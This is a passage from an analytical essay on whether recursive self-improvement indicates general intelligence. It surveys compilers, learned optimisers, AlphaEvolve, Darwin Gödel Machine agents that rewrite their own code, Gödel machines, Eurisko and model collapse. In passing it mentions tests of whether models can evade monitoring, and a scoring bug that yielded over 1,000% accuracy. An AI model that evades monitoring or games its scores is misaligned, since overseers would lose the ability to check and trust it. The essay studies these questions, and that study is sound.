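Chalmers's argument works if one important H rises with G, whereas general intelligence requires a very wide range of them to rise, including abilities nobody has thought to test. If they all did, self-improvement would be excellent evidence of general intelligence, but only because these abilities happen to rise together, not because that is what "generally intelligent" means. The assumption that G keeps growing in proportion is also open to dispute. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Chalmers and others rely on growth assumptions for which they have too little support.

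### Doing a task and getting better at it

In his 2016 paper *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh argues that believers in an intelligence explosion confuse being intelligent at a task with being able to improve one's intelligence at it. Most native speakers of Portuguese, for example, speak it very well but don't know how to help anyone learn it faster. Yampolskiy answers Walsh's paper point by point.

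Walsh illustrates the confusion with Chalmers's remark that once people have produced an AI by machine learning, they will probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm and get something better. "Confusion" seems a little harsh, because, as Yampolskiy notes, Chalmers openly states his assumption that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation. But Walsh is right that this assumption needs its own argument.

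Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence is by definition better than humans in every domain, including AI research, so it would be better than humans at improving its successor, up to any physical limits. He adds that nobody knows whether intelligence can be improved in this way, and he concludes that Walsh's objection is probably the strongest of those he considers.

The reply works for superintelligence because its definition includes superiority at AI research, but the definition of general intelligence does not. A system could learn chemistry, law, Portuguese and AI research as well as most people do and still be unable to build anything better than itself, as is true of most people who take a machine-learning course.

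Walsh's distinction does not remove the yardstick problem. A defender could ask only whether the new version is better at improving, rather than better at tasks, but it has to be better at improving something. A fair test would give the old and new versions the same starting model, the same hardware and a month each to build a successor. The judges would still need a yardstick to decide which successor was better. The recursive version of the definition therefore needs its yardstick twice, because judging how well a system improves things requires judging what it produces as well.

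### The dispute over perplexity

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about how to measure progress from one model to the next. They wanted a measure that AI companies could use to set limits, so that no company would pass a given level before it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Although they weren't trying to define general intelligence, they had to choose what to measure, and they had data on real models.

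*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If it always gives the correct token a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2. If the probability is always 1/4, its perplexity is 4. A lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers usually report its logarithm, also called the loss. Good prediction makes compression possible, because a program can store likely tokens in fewer bits. Pachocki believes that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training better compressors.

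*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) had already found a nearly linear relationship between how many bits language models needed to compress text and how well they did on benchmarks. The correlation was about −0.95 in each area tested, across models of various sizes and designs. Constantin (2026) reported for The Next Web, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed Pachocki's proposal at the end of November and called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ".

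In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki suggests that perplexity could provide "a shared benchmark for general intelligence", and that it could do so "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process". If he is right, a model's perplexity would measure its general intelligence whether people improved it or it improved itself.

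Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, doubted that perplexity was enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called it an excellent research tool but pointed out that it measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches the model skills such as solving science problems and writing code. His best evidence, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), was a comparison of OpenAI models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses of about 0.90, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four, about 0.876, and scored 137.

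If GPT-4o had turned itself into o3 with no human help, it would have gained 22 points on the index but shown no improvement in perplexity. If o3 had turned itself into GPT-4.5, its perplexity would have improved but its index score would have fallen. Whether either change counts as self-improvement therefore depends on which company's measure is used.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) noticed that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concluded that nearly all the company's progress came from later stages of training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that, among reasoning models anyone can download, scores on the capabilities index at any given perplexity still rose about half as fast as the scores of the best such models overall. Ivanov wasn't sure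 that the result would apply to the leading companies' private models.

So a connection that looked almost like a law in 2024 turned out to depend partly on how companies trained their models. Chalmers's claim that H will rise with G could fail in the same way. Two abilities can rise together for years because one method produces both, then stop doing so when engineers find another method.

Perplexity also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Companies do this differently, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose a model gives the correct word a probability of 1/4. If the word is one token, the perplexity is 4. If the word is two tokens and the model gives each a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2, although the probability of the whole word is still 1/4. A system could therefore seem to have improved dramatically when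 it had only changed how it divided up its text.

OpenAI avoided this to some extent by testing its models on one fixed set of text from its own codebase. On that set, as Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated, the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. This looks like the kind of acceleration that the recursive version of the definition would lead one to look for. But a fixed set of one company's code is also a fixed task, though a rich one, and a model could get better at predicting it without getting better at much else. (Ivanov's result was about the same for code and for ordinary web text, which is some reassurance.)

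Even an agreed measure may not show how much better a model has become. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, benchmark scores can usually rank models but can't show the size of the gap between them. The weak version of the definition needs only the ranking, but Chalmers's "in proportion" needs the size of the gap, which depends on the scale. If the natural logarithm of perplexity falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and then to 0.7, the two gains are equal on that scale. Perplexity itself falls from 2.46 to 2.23 and then to 2.01, so the second gain is slightly smaller than the first. Nothing about the models determines which scale to use.

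Faisal reports that Kaplan wanted companies to track several measures instead of a single number: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a separate measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. He would have little reason to ask for a separate measure of research speedup if a model's general capability already determined how good it was at improving AI.

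## Narrow programs that improve themselves

If a model's general capability doesn't determine how good it is at improving AI, a system might be good at improving itself and bad at nearly everything else. One clear example of such a system would show that self-improvement is not sufficient for general intelligence. The candidates range from ordinary compilers to agents that rewrite their own code, and the more impressive ones are harder to classify.

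### A compiler that compiles itself

A compiler translates source code, the text that programmers write, into instructions that a processor can run. An optimising compiler also looks for faster ways to do the same work. For example, if a program recalculates the same number on every pass through a loop, the compiler can move the calculation outside the loop so that it happens only once.

A compiler is also a program with source code of its own, so it can compile itself:

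1. Programmers write a new optimising compiler and translate it with an old compiler that does no optimising. The result, version A, speeds up other programs but runs slowly itself.
2. They give version A its own source code. It optimises the code as it translates, and the result, version B, does exactly what version A does, only faster.
3. They give version B the same source code. Version B follows the same rules as version A, so it produces an exact copy of version B, and the gains stop.

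Suppose version A of the compiler takes ten minutes to compile a large program and version B takes eight. If "better" means faster at compiling, the compiler has produced a better version of itself, so it meets the weak version of the definition. But it still can't draw up a bus timetable or learn to, so the weak version wrongly counts a narrow program as generally intelligent.

Yampolskiy uses a similar example, with illustrative gains of perhaps 20% on the first round, 3% on the second and, after a few more, nothing. The compiler above could never make that second gain, but one that stops looking for optimisations after a minute could, because it gets further in that minute once it runs faster. The gain then improves the process that produced it, so for a round or two this compiler meets the recursive version of the definition. Yampolskiy doesn't count it as recursive self-improvement,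 because he reserves the term for systems that could repeatedly replace their whole approach.

The weak version allows outside help, so a defender can't exclude the compiler because people wrote it and typed the commands. A better objection is that speed isn't real improvement, which was Hall's view. Ruling out speed would exclude the compiler, but not programs that get better at training other programs.

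### Optimisers that train one another

Engineers train a neural network by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps to reduce its errors. The rule that sets each step is an optimiser. Most engineers use one that people designed, such as Adam, and tune its learning rate, which controls the size of the steps. A learned optimiser is a neural network that makes the adjustments instead.

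Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, trained a learned optimiser on about 6,000 small tasks, including image classification and language modelling. They then used it to train new learned optimisers from scratch, a job unlike any of those tasks. It did about as well as a hand-tuned Adam for 10,000 updates, after which its results got worse. They compared using a learned optimiser to train others like it to the first time a compiler is complete enough to compile itself.

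Matching Adam isn't yet self-improvement, and Adam had trained the first optimiser. A few months later, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) trained optimisers without Adam in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*. They started with ten optimisers with random weights and had them train one another. About every three hours, the system compared two of them on 100 tasks and kept the better one and the optimiser that had been training it. At first the optimisers learned slowly or not at all. After some days a few began to work, which made them better at training the rest, and progress sped up. After ten days on a cluster of 500,000 processor cores, the system had produced optimisers that beat Adam even when the researchers tuned Adam's learning rate separately for each task.

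This is recursive self-improvement. Improvement was measured by average performance across the tasks, and it came from changes to the optimisers' weights. People chose the tasks, the design of the networks and the rules of the contest. The final comparison with Adam used the same kinds of task that the optimisers had trained on, so it is weak evidence of how they would perform on unfamiliar ones. The 2020 optimiser had mixed results on unfamiliar tasks. It did slightly worse than tuned rivals on a large image-classification task, and it broke down on a smaller one when the settings were too far from those it had trained on.

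These optimisers can train both language models and image classifiers, but they are still narrow because they do the same task each time. They take in measurements of a network's errors and put out adjustments to its weights. An optimiser doesn't learn to predict text itself when it trains a network to do so.

### Recursion with nothing else in it

*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) reduced the idea to a simple mathematical process. Each program in a finite set only proposes programs from that set at random, with its own fixed probabilities. If the proposed program scores better than the current one, it replaces it. Otherwise the current program proposes again.

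A program's score is the average number of proposals it needs before the process reaches the best program in the set. A lower score is better, so a program can replace the current one only if it leads to the best program in fewer proposals on average.

One of Wang's examples has four programs, with P1 the best.

- P2 proposes P1 three-quarters of the time. Its only other proposal is P3, which turns out to have a worse score, so nothing happens. It needs 4/3 proposals on average.
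- P3 proposes all four equally often. A quarter of the time it reaches P1 directly, and a quarter of the time it hands over to P2, which needs another 4/3. Otherwise it has to try again. If E is its score, then E = 1 + ¼ × 4/3 + ½E, which gives 8/3, or about 2.67.
- P4 never proposes P1, but it proposes P2 58% of the time and itself the rest. Its score comes from E = 1 + 0.58 × 4/3 + 0.42E, which gives about 3.06.

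If the process starts at P4, it moves to P2 and then to P1, and each program is better than the last at finding improvements.

Wang simulated sets ranging from 2 programs to 2²⁰ (just over a million). Each doubling of the set added roughly the same number of steps. This is much more efficient than pure guessing, which would need about a million tries, on average, to find the best program in the largest set. The process found the best program in all 100 runs on a set of that size.

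Wang points out that somebody has to compute all the scores in advance, which takes longer than checking every program in the set, so the method saves no computation in practice. The programs are still a clear counterexample, because they meet the recursive version and have no other ability. Whoever computed the scores did all the difficult work, as a defender could point out, but the recursive version allows outside help.

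### AlphaEvolve and a 1% saving

The remaining cases are real systems that run on large language models. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent in which the company's Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the better programs become the starting point for more changes.

Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up a routine for multiplying large matrices that Gemini models rely on in training. The routine became 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Running 23% faster saves about 19% of the routine's time, so the two figures are consistent if the routine took up about a twentieth of the training time. In that case, even an infinitely fast routine would have saved only about 5%.

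AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it helped to train the kind of model it depends on. Measured by training time, this meets the weak version. It barely meets the recursive version, because a model that takes 1% less time to train is no better at finding faster routines. Google could use the saved time for extra training, which might make the next AlphaEvolve very slightly better.

People did much of the work. A user has to describe the problem and write a first program, usually a naive one. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically also supplies the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that expert users spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would steer the system towards valid solutions.

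AlphaEvolve is much less narrow than a compiler. Google DeepMind tried it on more than 50 open problems in several branches of mathematics, and it matched the best known solution in roughly 75% of cases and beat it in 20%. It also found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. But this range comes from Gemini and the evaluators, and Google DeepMind doesn't report that any of these abilities improved because the routine ran faster.

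### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

A coding agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the ordinary code around the model that contains its instructions, tools and working procedure. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which lets an agent rewrite its own scaffold but leaves the model unchanged.

The system keeps an archive of agents, starting with one that has only two tools. In each round it picks an agent from the archive, favouring those that score well and have produced few new agents. The agent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new agent on coding problems and adds it to the archive if it works and can still edit code. Because weaker agents stay in the archive, a change that lowers the score can later lead to a better agent.

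After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of problems on SWE-bench, a test made from real software repositories, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The score reached 38% on the 50 Polyglot problems that the system used during the run, so some of the gain was specific to those problems. The agents added tools for viewing and editing parts of a file instead of the whole file, and began making several attempts and choosing the best.

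Some of this improvement was recursive. When Zhang and colleagues had the first agent make all the modifications, scores rose early and then levelled off, whereas agents that modified themselves kept improving. Recursion works here because modifying a scaffold is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at modifying scaffolds. People still chose the model, the tests and the rules for selecting agents from the archive.

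Later systems changed how the search works. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also let an agent compare its failures on several problems, or study how an agent from another line of descent handled the same problem. They ran their machine (MGM) and HGM with the same starting agent, model and number of tests.

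The table shows the percentage of problems solved before and after self-improvement, first on the test that guided each run and then on a different test.

| System | Test that guided the run | Before → after | Different test | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | SWE-bench | 20.0 → 50.0 | Polyglot | 14.2 → 28.9 |
| DGM | Polyglot | 14.2 → 30.7 | SWE-bench | 20.0 → 24.5 |
| HGM | Polyglot | 50.8 → 77.9 | SWE-bench Pro | 16.7 → 13.3 |
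| HGM | Polyglot | 50.8 → 77.9 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7 → 43.3 |
| MGM | Polyglot | 50.8 → 93.2 | SWE-bench Pro | 16.7 → 26.7 |
| MGM | Polyglot | 50.8 → 93.2 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7 → 55.0 |

The last four rows come from small subsets of each test. Liu and colleagues give 93.3% as their main result, but that is the score on all 225 Polyglot problems. The 50.8% comes from a subset of about 60, and the comparable figure is 93.2%.

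Most of the gains partly carried over. But HGM's agent gained 27 points on one coding test and lost 3.4 on another, though with samples this small that loss may be only a couple of problems. Every test in the table is about coding, and Liu and colleagues say their results don't show that the method would work for other kinds of agent.

In *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), some of the DGM's creators ran the original system on two tasks outside coding: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and designing the rewards that train a simulated robot. Its median score was 0 on both. The first agent also scored 0 on the papers, simply because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so these scores alone don't prove that the DGM is narrow. When people rewrote the DGM's fixed instructions to suit each task, the scores rose to 0.59 and 0.348.

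The same researchers then built hyperagents, which can also rewrite the part of the program that decides what to change. These reached 0.71 and 0.372 without custom instructions. Next, the researchers had hyperagents that had developed on papers and robots build agents to grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 rounds, the best of these graders had a median score of 0.63, compared with 0 without the earlier practice. Transferring only the part that makes improvements gave 0.62, so nearly all of the benefit came from that part. It had developed general methods, such as keeping a record of which changes had helped.

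This is the best evidence in any of these cases that recursion can bring breadth, because the ability to produce skills in a new domain improved. But it is weaker than it looks, partly because the 0 was another formatting failure, so part of the gain came from learning how to present an answer. When the experiment ran for 200 rounds and the improving part could keep changing, hyperagents with no earlier practice reached 0.61, against 0.64 for those that had it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. People also supplied graded examples for each new task, and the reasoning all came from a language model that already had extensive mathematical knowledge.

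Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own means of improvement, and that the DGM still depends on tests and criteria from people. The hyperagents seem to be at least a modest exception to the first claim. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) reduces the dependence on fixed tests by letting the evaluators evolve along with the agents, so the criteria change between stages of the search. This allowed work on writing papers and proofs, which no fixed test can score directly.

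The DGM and its successors are therefore not clear counterexamples. Their self-improvement was mostly narrow, but they run on models that people had already trained on a vast range of subjects.

### A machine that only wants to win at checkers

The DGM is named after a theoretical design that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003). The design is a program with two parts that run side by side. One works on the problem, and the other searches for proofs that a change to the program's code would be worth making. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its code, whatever its makers know about its surroundings, and a utility function, which is a formula for what counts as success. It makes a change when it finds a proof that doing so now would give higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. Leaving the code as it is includes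 continuing to search, so the proof has to show that the change is better than waiting for another one.

A change can replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher, so the design is as recursive as a program can be. Zhang and colleagues say that finding such proofs is impossible in practice for most useful changes, which is why the DGM relies on tests instead. But a definition also has to classify possible machines correctly, so the proof-based design is still a fair test of it.

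The utility function can be very narrow. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine only has to find the shortest round trip through a set of points before time runs out. Suppose instead that the utility is 1 if the machine wins a particular game of checkers and 0 if it doesn't. It might rewrite the way it chooses moves. It might also rewrite its proof searcher to find useful checkers changes sooner, which would make it better at improving itself. But it would have no reason to learn Portuguese, because that wouldn't help it win the game.

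A defender can reply that this machine is generally intelligent and only its goal is narrow, like a brilliant person who cares only about checkers. That seems right at the start, because the original proof searcher could work on any formally stated problem. Schmidhuber calls these machines universal problem solvers.

But the machine can remove its own generality. Schmidhuber notes that if the most rewarding behaviour is simple and repetitive, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, which would also end its self-improvement. A less drastic change might replace the searcher with a faster one that only handles proofs about checkers programs. The machine could then keep improving both its play and its search for better play, but it couldn't pursue a new goal if given one. Whether it could prove such a change worthwhile would depend on the axioms and the time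 left, but nothing in the design rules the change out. Recursive self-improvement alone therefore doesn't seem to require generality.

### Does improving AI require many skills?

The best reply to all of these examples is that their self-improvement is shallow. Improving a modern AI system deeply requires AI research, which involves reading papers, writing code, designing experiments, working out why they failed and deciding what to try next. A narrow program would stall without these skills, and it would no longer be narrow if it acquired them.

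The cases so far offer some support for this. The compiler stops after one gain, and the DGM levels off if its improver stays the same. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, Schlak (2026) reported in July that no AI could yet create a complete, improved copy of itself. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, told Schlak that people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and that AI isn't good enough at judging its own results. Choosing what to work on and judging the outcome are useful in almost any domain. Schmidhuber told Schlak that the real leap will come when robots can use the tools and machines that only people can operate now, which would take a very broad set of skills.

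The LessWrong post *Horizontal vs vertical generality* provides a way to test the reply. It defines horizontal generality as the ability to contribute to many different tasks, as a calculator or a search engine does, and vertical generality as the ability to complete a task efficiently with minimal outside help, as animals and plants do. The post measures both against an imagined long list of tasks that begins with inventing a profitable AI system, building a skyscraper, and being a cat that catches mice and raises kittens. Horizontal generality is the number of tasks that something can contribute to, so for these three a cat scores 1, a calculator 2 and a superintelligence 3. Vertical generality is the share of the thinking within one task that it can do itself.

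One commenter considered an AI that could do everything OpenAI's research and development group does, without human help, to be vertically general but not horizontally general. It might not be able to drive a car, use a spoon, watch a video or hold a conversation in real time. If so, a system could greatly improve itself and still be narrow.

But the missing abilities don't show that. Plenty of people can't drive, and someone who communicated only by letter could still be an excellent chemist. It matters more whether this AI could learn tax law, and a system that did everything a research group does, including making sense of unfamiliar papers, very probably could. By the post's count, it would also contribute to a great many tasks, since even a calculator helps with two of the three.

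The author replied that the AI might not be vertically general either, because people would have to provide its electricity and look after its hardware. The commenter thought electricity could count as part of the environment, like air for a cat, and imagined an AI that paid for its own power and computing by selling access to improved versions of itself. The author accepted that. But such an AI would also have to set prices, deal with customers and negotiate contracts, so each task it took over from people would add a skill it could use elsewhere.

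Even so, doing every step of a task doesn't always require broad abilities. A cat can do everything it needs to do to live, but it can't do accounting. Whether AI research requires breadth depends on how varied its steps are, and the way people do research may be a poor guide to that, because people bring broad skills to every job. A narrow system might make a lot of progress by proposing changes to a training program, testing them on small models and keeping whatever scored well. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) works in a similar way, but it can't show how much progress a narrow system would make, because the model that proposes its changes isn't narrow.

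The objection defeats the weak version of the definition, which requires only one improvement, because the compiler makes one. It also defeats the recursive version as stated, because the learned optimisers and Wang's programs meet it. A defender could add that the recursion must go deep enough to require real AI research, but whether that would exclude every narrow system is an empirical question. The objection fails against the open-ended version, because a narrow program can't reach every attainable level of skill in every domain. But the words "in any domain" are what exclude narrow programs, and they would do so even if the definition didn't mention self-improvement.

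## Why self-improvement can stop short of general intelligence

A narrow program can stop improving before it becomes broad. If it kept improving for long enough, it might become broad, and the definition would have classified it correctly, though slightly early. Which of these happens depends on how each gain compares with the one before it.

### A ceiling from shrinking gains

Suppose a system starts with an ability of C = 100 on some scale, and general intelligence begins at 150. (Nobody has such a scale, but the argument works in any units.) Its gains follow the same series as in the LessWrong debate about a threshold, with a first gain of g = 10 points and each later gain r times the last. After n rounds, its ability is

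C + g × (1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

With r below 1, ability approaches a ceiling of C + g/(1 − r).

| Rounds completed | Ability if r = 0.5 | Ability if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 115 | 119 |
| 3 | 117.5 | 127.1 |
| 6 | 119.7 | 146.9 |
| 7 | 119.8 | 152.2 |
| Ceiling | 120 | 200 |

Both systems improve themselves in every round, and their records are identical after the first. The system with r = 0.9 becomes generally intelligent in its seventh round, but the system with r = 0.5 never does.

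The system that stops at 120 may even be getting better at improving itself. Suppose each version is twice as good as the last at finding improvements, but each new improvement is four times as hard to find. Each gain is then half the size of the one before.

### No ceiling, and 47,000 years

A system can also stall even if its ability has no upper limit. In a reply to the LessWrong comment that proposed the open-ended version, one reader imagined a system that makes random changes to itself and keeps the ones that test well. The reader measured ability with Elo ratings, as in chess, but applied them to choosing actions in the world. A 200-point lead means making the better choice 76% of the time.

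The system starts 1,000 points below an average human. It finds its first 100-point gain in a week, and each later gain takes five times as long as the last. It needs ten gains to reach the human level, which takes

1 + 5 + 25 + … + 5⁹ = (5¹⁰ − 1)/4 ≈ 2.44 million weeks

or about 47,000 years. The tenth gain alone takes about 37,000 of those years, and the eleventh would take 187,000.

Progress would still slow down on faster hardware. On a computer a million times as fast, the system would match an average human in 17 days, but the next three gains would take about ten weeks, most of a year, and nearly five years. The system can still reach any level eventually, so it meets the open-ended version as stated. The commenter who had proposed that version accepted that it needed an unstated time limit of a few years.

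### The bootstrap fallacy

By 2007 so many learning programs had stalled that some AI researchers dismissed the idea that a machine could improve itself without limit, calling it the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall sets out three arguments for their view before rejecting it.

One argument is that each species has a clear limit on the concepts it can form. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, and cats teach their kittens to hunt, but no chimpanzee will ever build an artificial chimpanzee mind, however long it tries. Humans may have such a limit too, since they learn fast in childhood, in well-defined phases, and then settle into a fairly stable understanding of the world. Nobody has ever observed a mind that improves without limit, so anyone who believes in one has to explain how it would work.

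The argument from experience is that AI researchers had spent fifty years trying and failing to build programs that extend their own abilities. The most obvious way for a program to do this is to write more code, but research on automatic programming largely stopped after about 1980. The main exception was genetic programming, which breeds programs by mutation and selection, and it kept running into a limit on how complex the programs could get. Of the three arguments, this one has weakened the most, because language models now write a great deal of code, including improvements to the scaffolds that run them.

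A more theoretical argument is based on inductive bias, the preference any learner must have for some explanations over others before the evidence settles the matter. Given the numbers 2, 4, 8, a learner that favours doubling expects 16, while one that favours steadily growing steps expects 14. A strong bias speeds up learning in subjects it fits but makes it unreliable in others. A learner quick enough to be useful would therefore have to be limited in what it can learn. Self-improvement doesn't obviously solve this, because the system uses its existing bias to choose which changes to try. It can get stuck at a version that no small change would improve, even though a very different version would be much better.

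Hall answers that a general learner can build up its bias from experience instead of starting with a fixed one, and that a scientific community can try many biases at once. He also thinks that the animals and programs in these arguments were all below universality, so we can infer little from their failures about minds that reach it. This is a good answer to the claim that unlimited self-improvement is impossible. But it doesn't defend the weak or recursive versions of the definition, because a program that improves for a while and then stalls below universality is still a counterexample to them.

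### AM and Eurisko

Hall's best examples of stalled programs are two by Douglas Lenat. One of them, AM, started with elementary ideas about sets and looked for interesting new concepts. Lenat reported in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977) that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in one hour, including the natural numbers and arithmetic. It also found that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way.

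AM chose what to explore using heuristics, which are rules of thumb about which experiments are worth trying. When it reached a new field of mathematics, it needed new heuristics suited to that field, and it couldn't find them. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown identify this as the program's ultimate limitation.

The natural remedy was to have AM study heuristics as if they were another branch of mathematics. If this had worked, AM would have been improving its own method of discovery. But AM created new concepts by making small changes to short programs written in Lisp. Lisp is closely related to mathematics, so these changes often produced something useful. For example, a program that multiplies two numbers becomes one that squares a number if it is changed to use the same number twice. Heuristics have no such relationship to Lisp, and Lenat reported in *EURISKO* (1983)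 that small changes to a good heuristic "almost always produced useless (often worse than useless) new rules".

For his next program, Eurisko, Lenat designed a language that split each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts, so that small changes would usually make sense again. He tried it in eight areas, including number theory, chip design and a naval fleet game called Traveller. In 1981 Eurisko won the Traveller tournament with a fleet based on principles it had discovered, although George Johnson notes that Lenat gave it some help. In one run it gradually ran out of things to try in Traveller, and after some days it merged that topic back into its general work on games. Lenat had also let Eurisko modify its own control code, but he found that this "has always resulted in bugs".

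Eurisko discovered some new heuristics that helped it discover others, so it arguably meets the recursive version of the definition, yet it was nowhere near general intelligence. It is less certain why these programs stalled. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, observed that the automated super-mathematicians that seemed likely after AM had not appeared. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich complained that nobody had run the follow-up studies needed to understand AM's successes and failures. Lenat's explanation is plausible, but its main source is Lenat himself, who built the programs.

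### The same loop with different models

The *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023), an early predecessor of the Darwin Gödel Machine, shows how much can depend on the parts of a system that the self-improvement loop doesn't change. STOP starts with a short program called an improver, which prompts a language model for better versions of some code, scores them and returns the best. It then runs the improver on its own code and scores each new improver by the quality of the solutions it produces.

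Zelikman and colleagues' main test was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. A hidden rule picks out some of the positions and labels each string by whether those positions contain an odd number of ones. A few of the labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4, the average score over five runs rose during the first one to three rounds of self-improvement. The researchers then tried an improver from the fourth round of a good run on five new tasks, and it beat the original improver on all of them. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on a logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations.

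With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, average performance fell over the rounds. Only three of the 25 runs with GPT-3.5 (12%) gained 3% or more. With the original improver, GPT-3.5 scored higher on the puzzle than GPT-4, 65% against 61%, but it was much worse at improving the improver. Some of its changes did little harm to a short solution but broke the improver's longer code.

All these models are now old, and stronger ones have gone much further with similar methods. But the experiment still shows the difference between improving the improver and improving the language model, which the word "self-improvement" tends to obscure. The loop could change only the improver, so no number of rounds would have turned GPT-3.5 into GPT-4. People had supplied the language model's ability, which determined whether the loop improved or worsened performance.

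### Models that learn from their own output

A system that also retrains its language model would avoid that limit, but it may have nothing new to learn if it trains only on text it has written itself. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) shows mathematically that when a successor learns purely by imitating a model, the best possible successor is an exact copy. If the old model ends a certain sentence with "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time, the best possible successor will do the same.

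Real training is worse than this because the student trains on only a sample of the model's output. Suppose a model uses some rare word in one sentence out of 1,000, and its student trains on 1,000 of its sentences. The chance that the word never appears is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and then the student may never learn it. Over many generations the rare cases disappear, which researchers call model collapse. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists both model collapse and a related problem, in which training can overwrite what a model learned in earlier rounds.

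Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained the language models LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B on their own output for ten generations in English, German and Turkish. Compositionality, which is how regularly the meaning of a phrase follows from its parts, rose at first and then fell. Anyone who stopped measuring early would have concluded that the models were improving themselves. Keeping only output that succeeded at a task prevented the fall, but discarding some of the output at random did not.

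So the loop must include a check, and models are often poor at checking their own work. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 review of introspection in language models reports that models asked to criticise and revise their own answers usually stop improving after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, the revised answers are often worse than the originals. Some models fail to fix a mistake even when shown where it is. An automatic score helps only if it measures the right thing. In an early version of the STOP puzzle, a change in the format of the program's answers led to a measured accuracy of over 1,000%.

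Even a real gain on one measure can hide a loss on another. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) describes earlier work that found a "self-improvement reversal", in which models became more likely to get a problem right on the first try, but their answers became less varied and they did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each of ten problems. Given twenty tries at each, it will almost certainly solve all ten. After training on its own most common answers, it always solves six of them and never solves the other four. Its first-try score has risen from 40% to 60%, but it can no longer solve all ten, however many tries it gets. The paper finds that once a model has extracted whatever it could still learn from its own answers, more training only teaches it to copy itself.

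*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) tested a lighter form of self-improvement, in which models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions but not their weights. Each model had nine runs. Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, stopped making changes in every run, typically after one to three rounds. In one run it wrote that it had tested 19 scenarios and "could not identify clear failure modes". Some other models kept making changes. Grok-4, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to keep lengthening their instructions, and one GPT-4o run reached 101 rounds without settling.

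It's hard to tell from this whether Claude stopped because its instructions were already good or because it couldn't see what was wrong with them. Either way, the model wasn't narrow, since it could write code, discuss law and translate Portuguese both before the first round and after the last. The loop stalled because rewriting instructions can improve a model's performance only to a limited extent.

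These findings apply to mostly closed loops. Running code against tests, checking a proof or doing an experiment gives a system information it didn't have. But each of these takes resources, and a system with good checks can still run short of data, computing power or time.

### Do the returns keep up with the difficulty?

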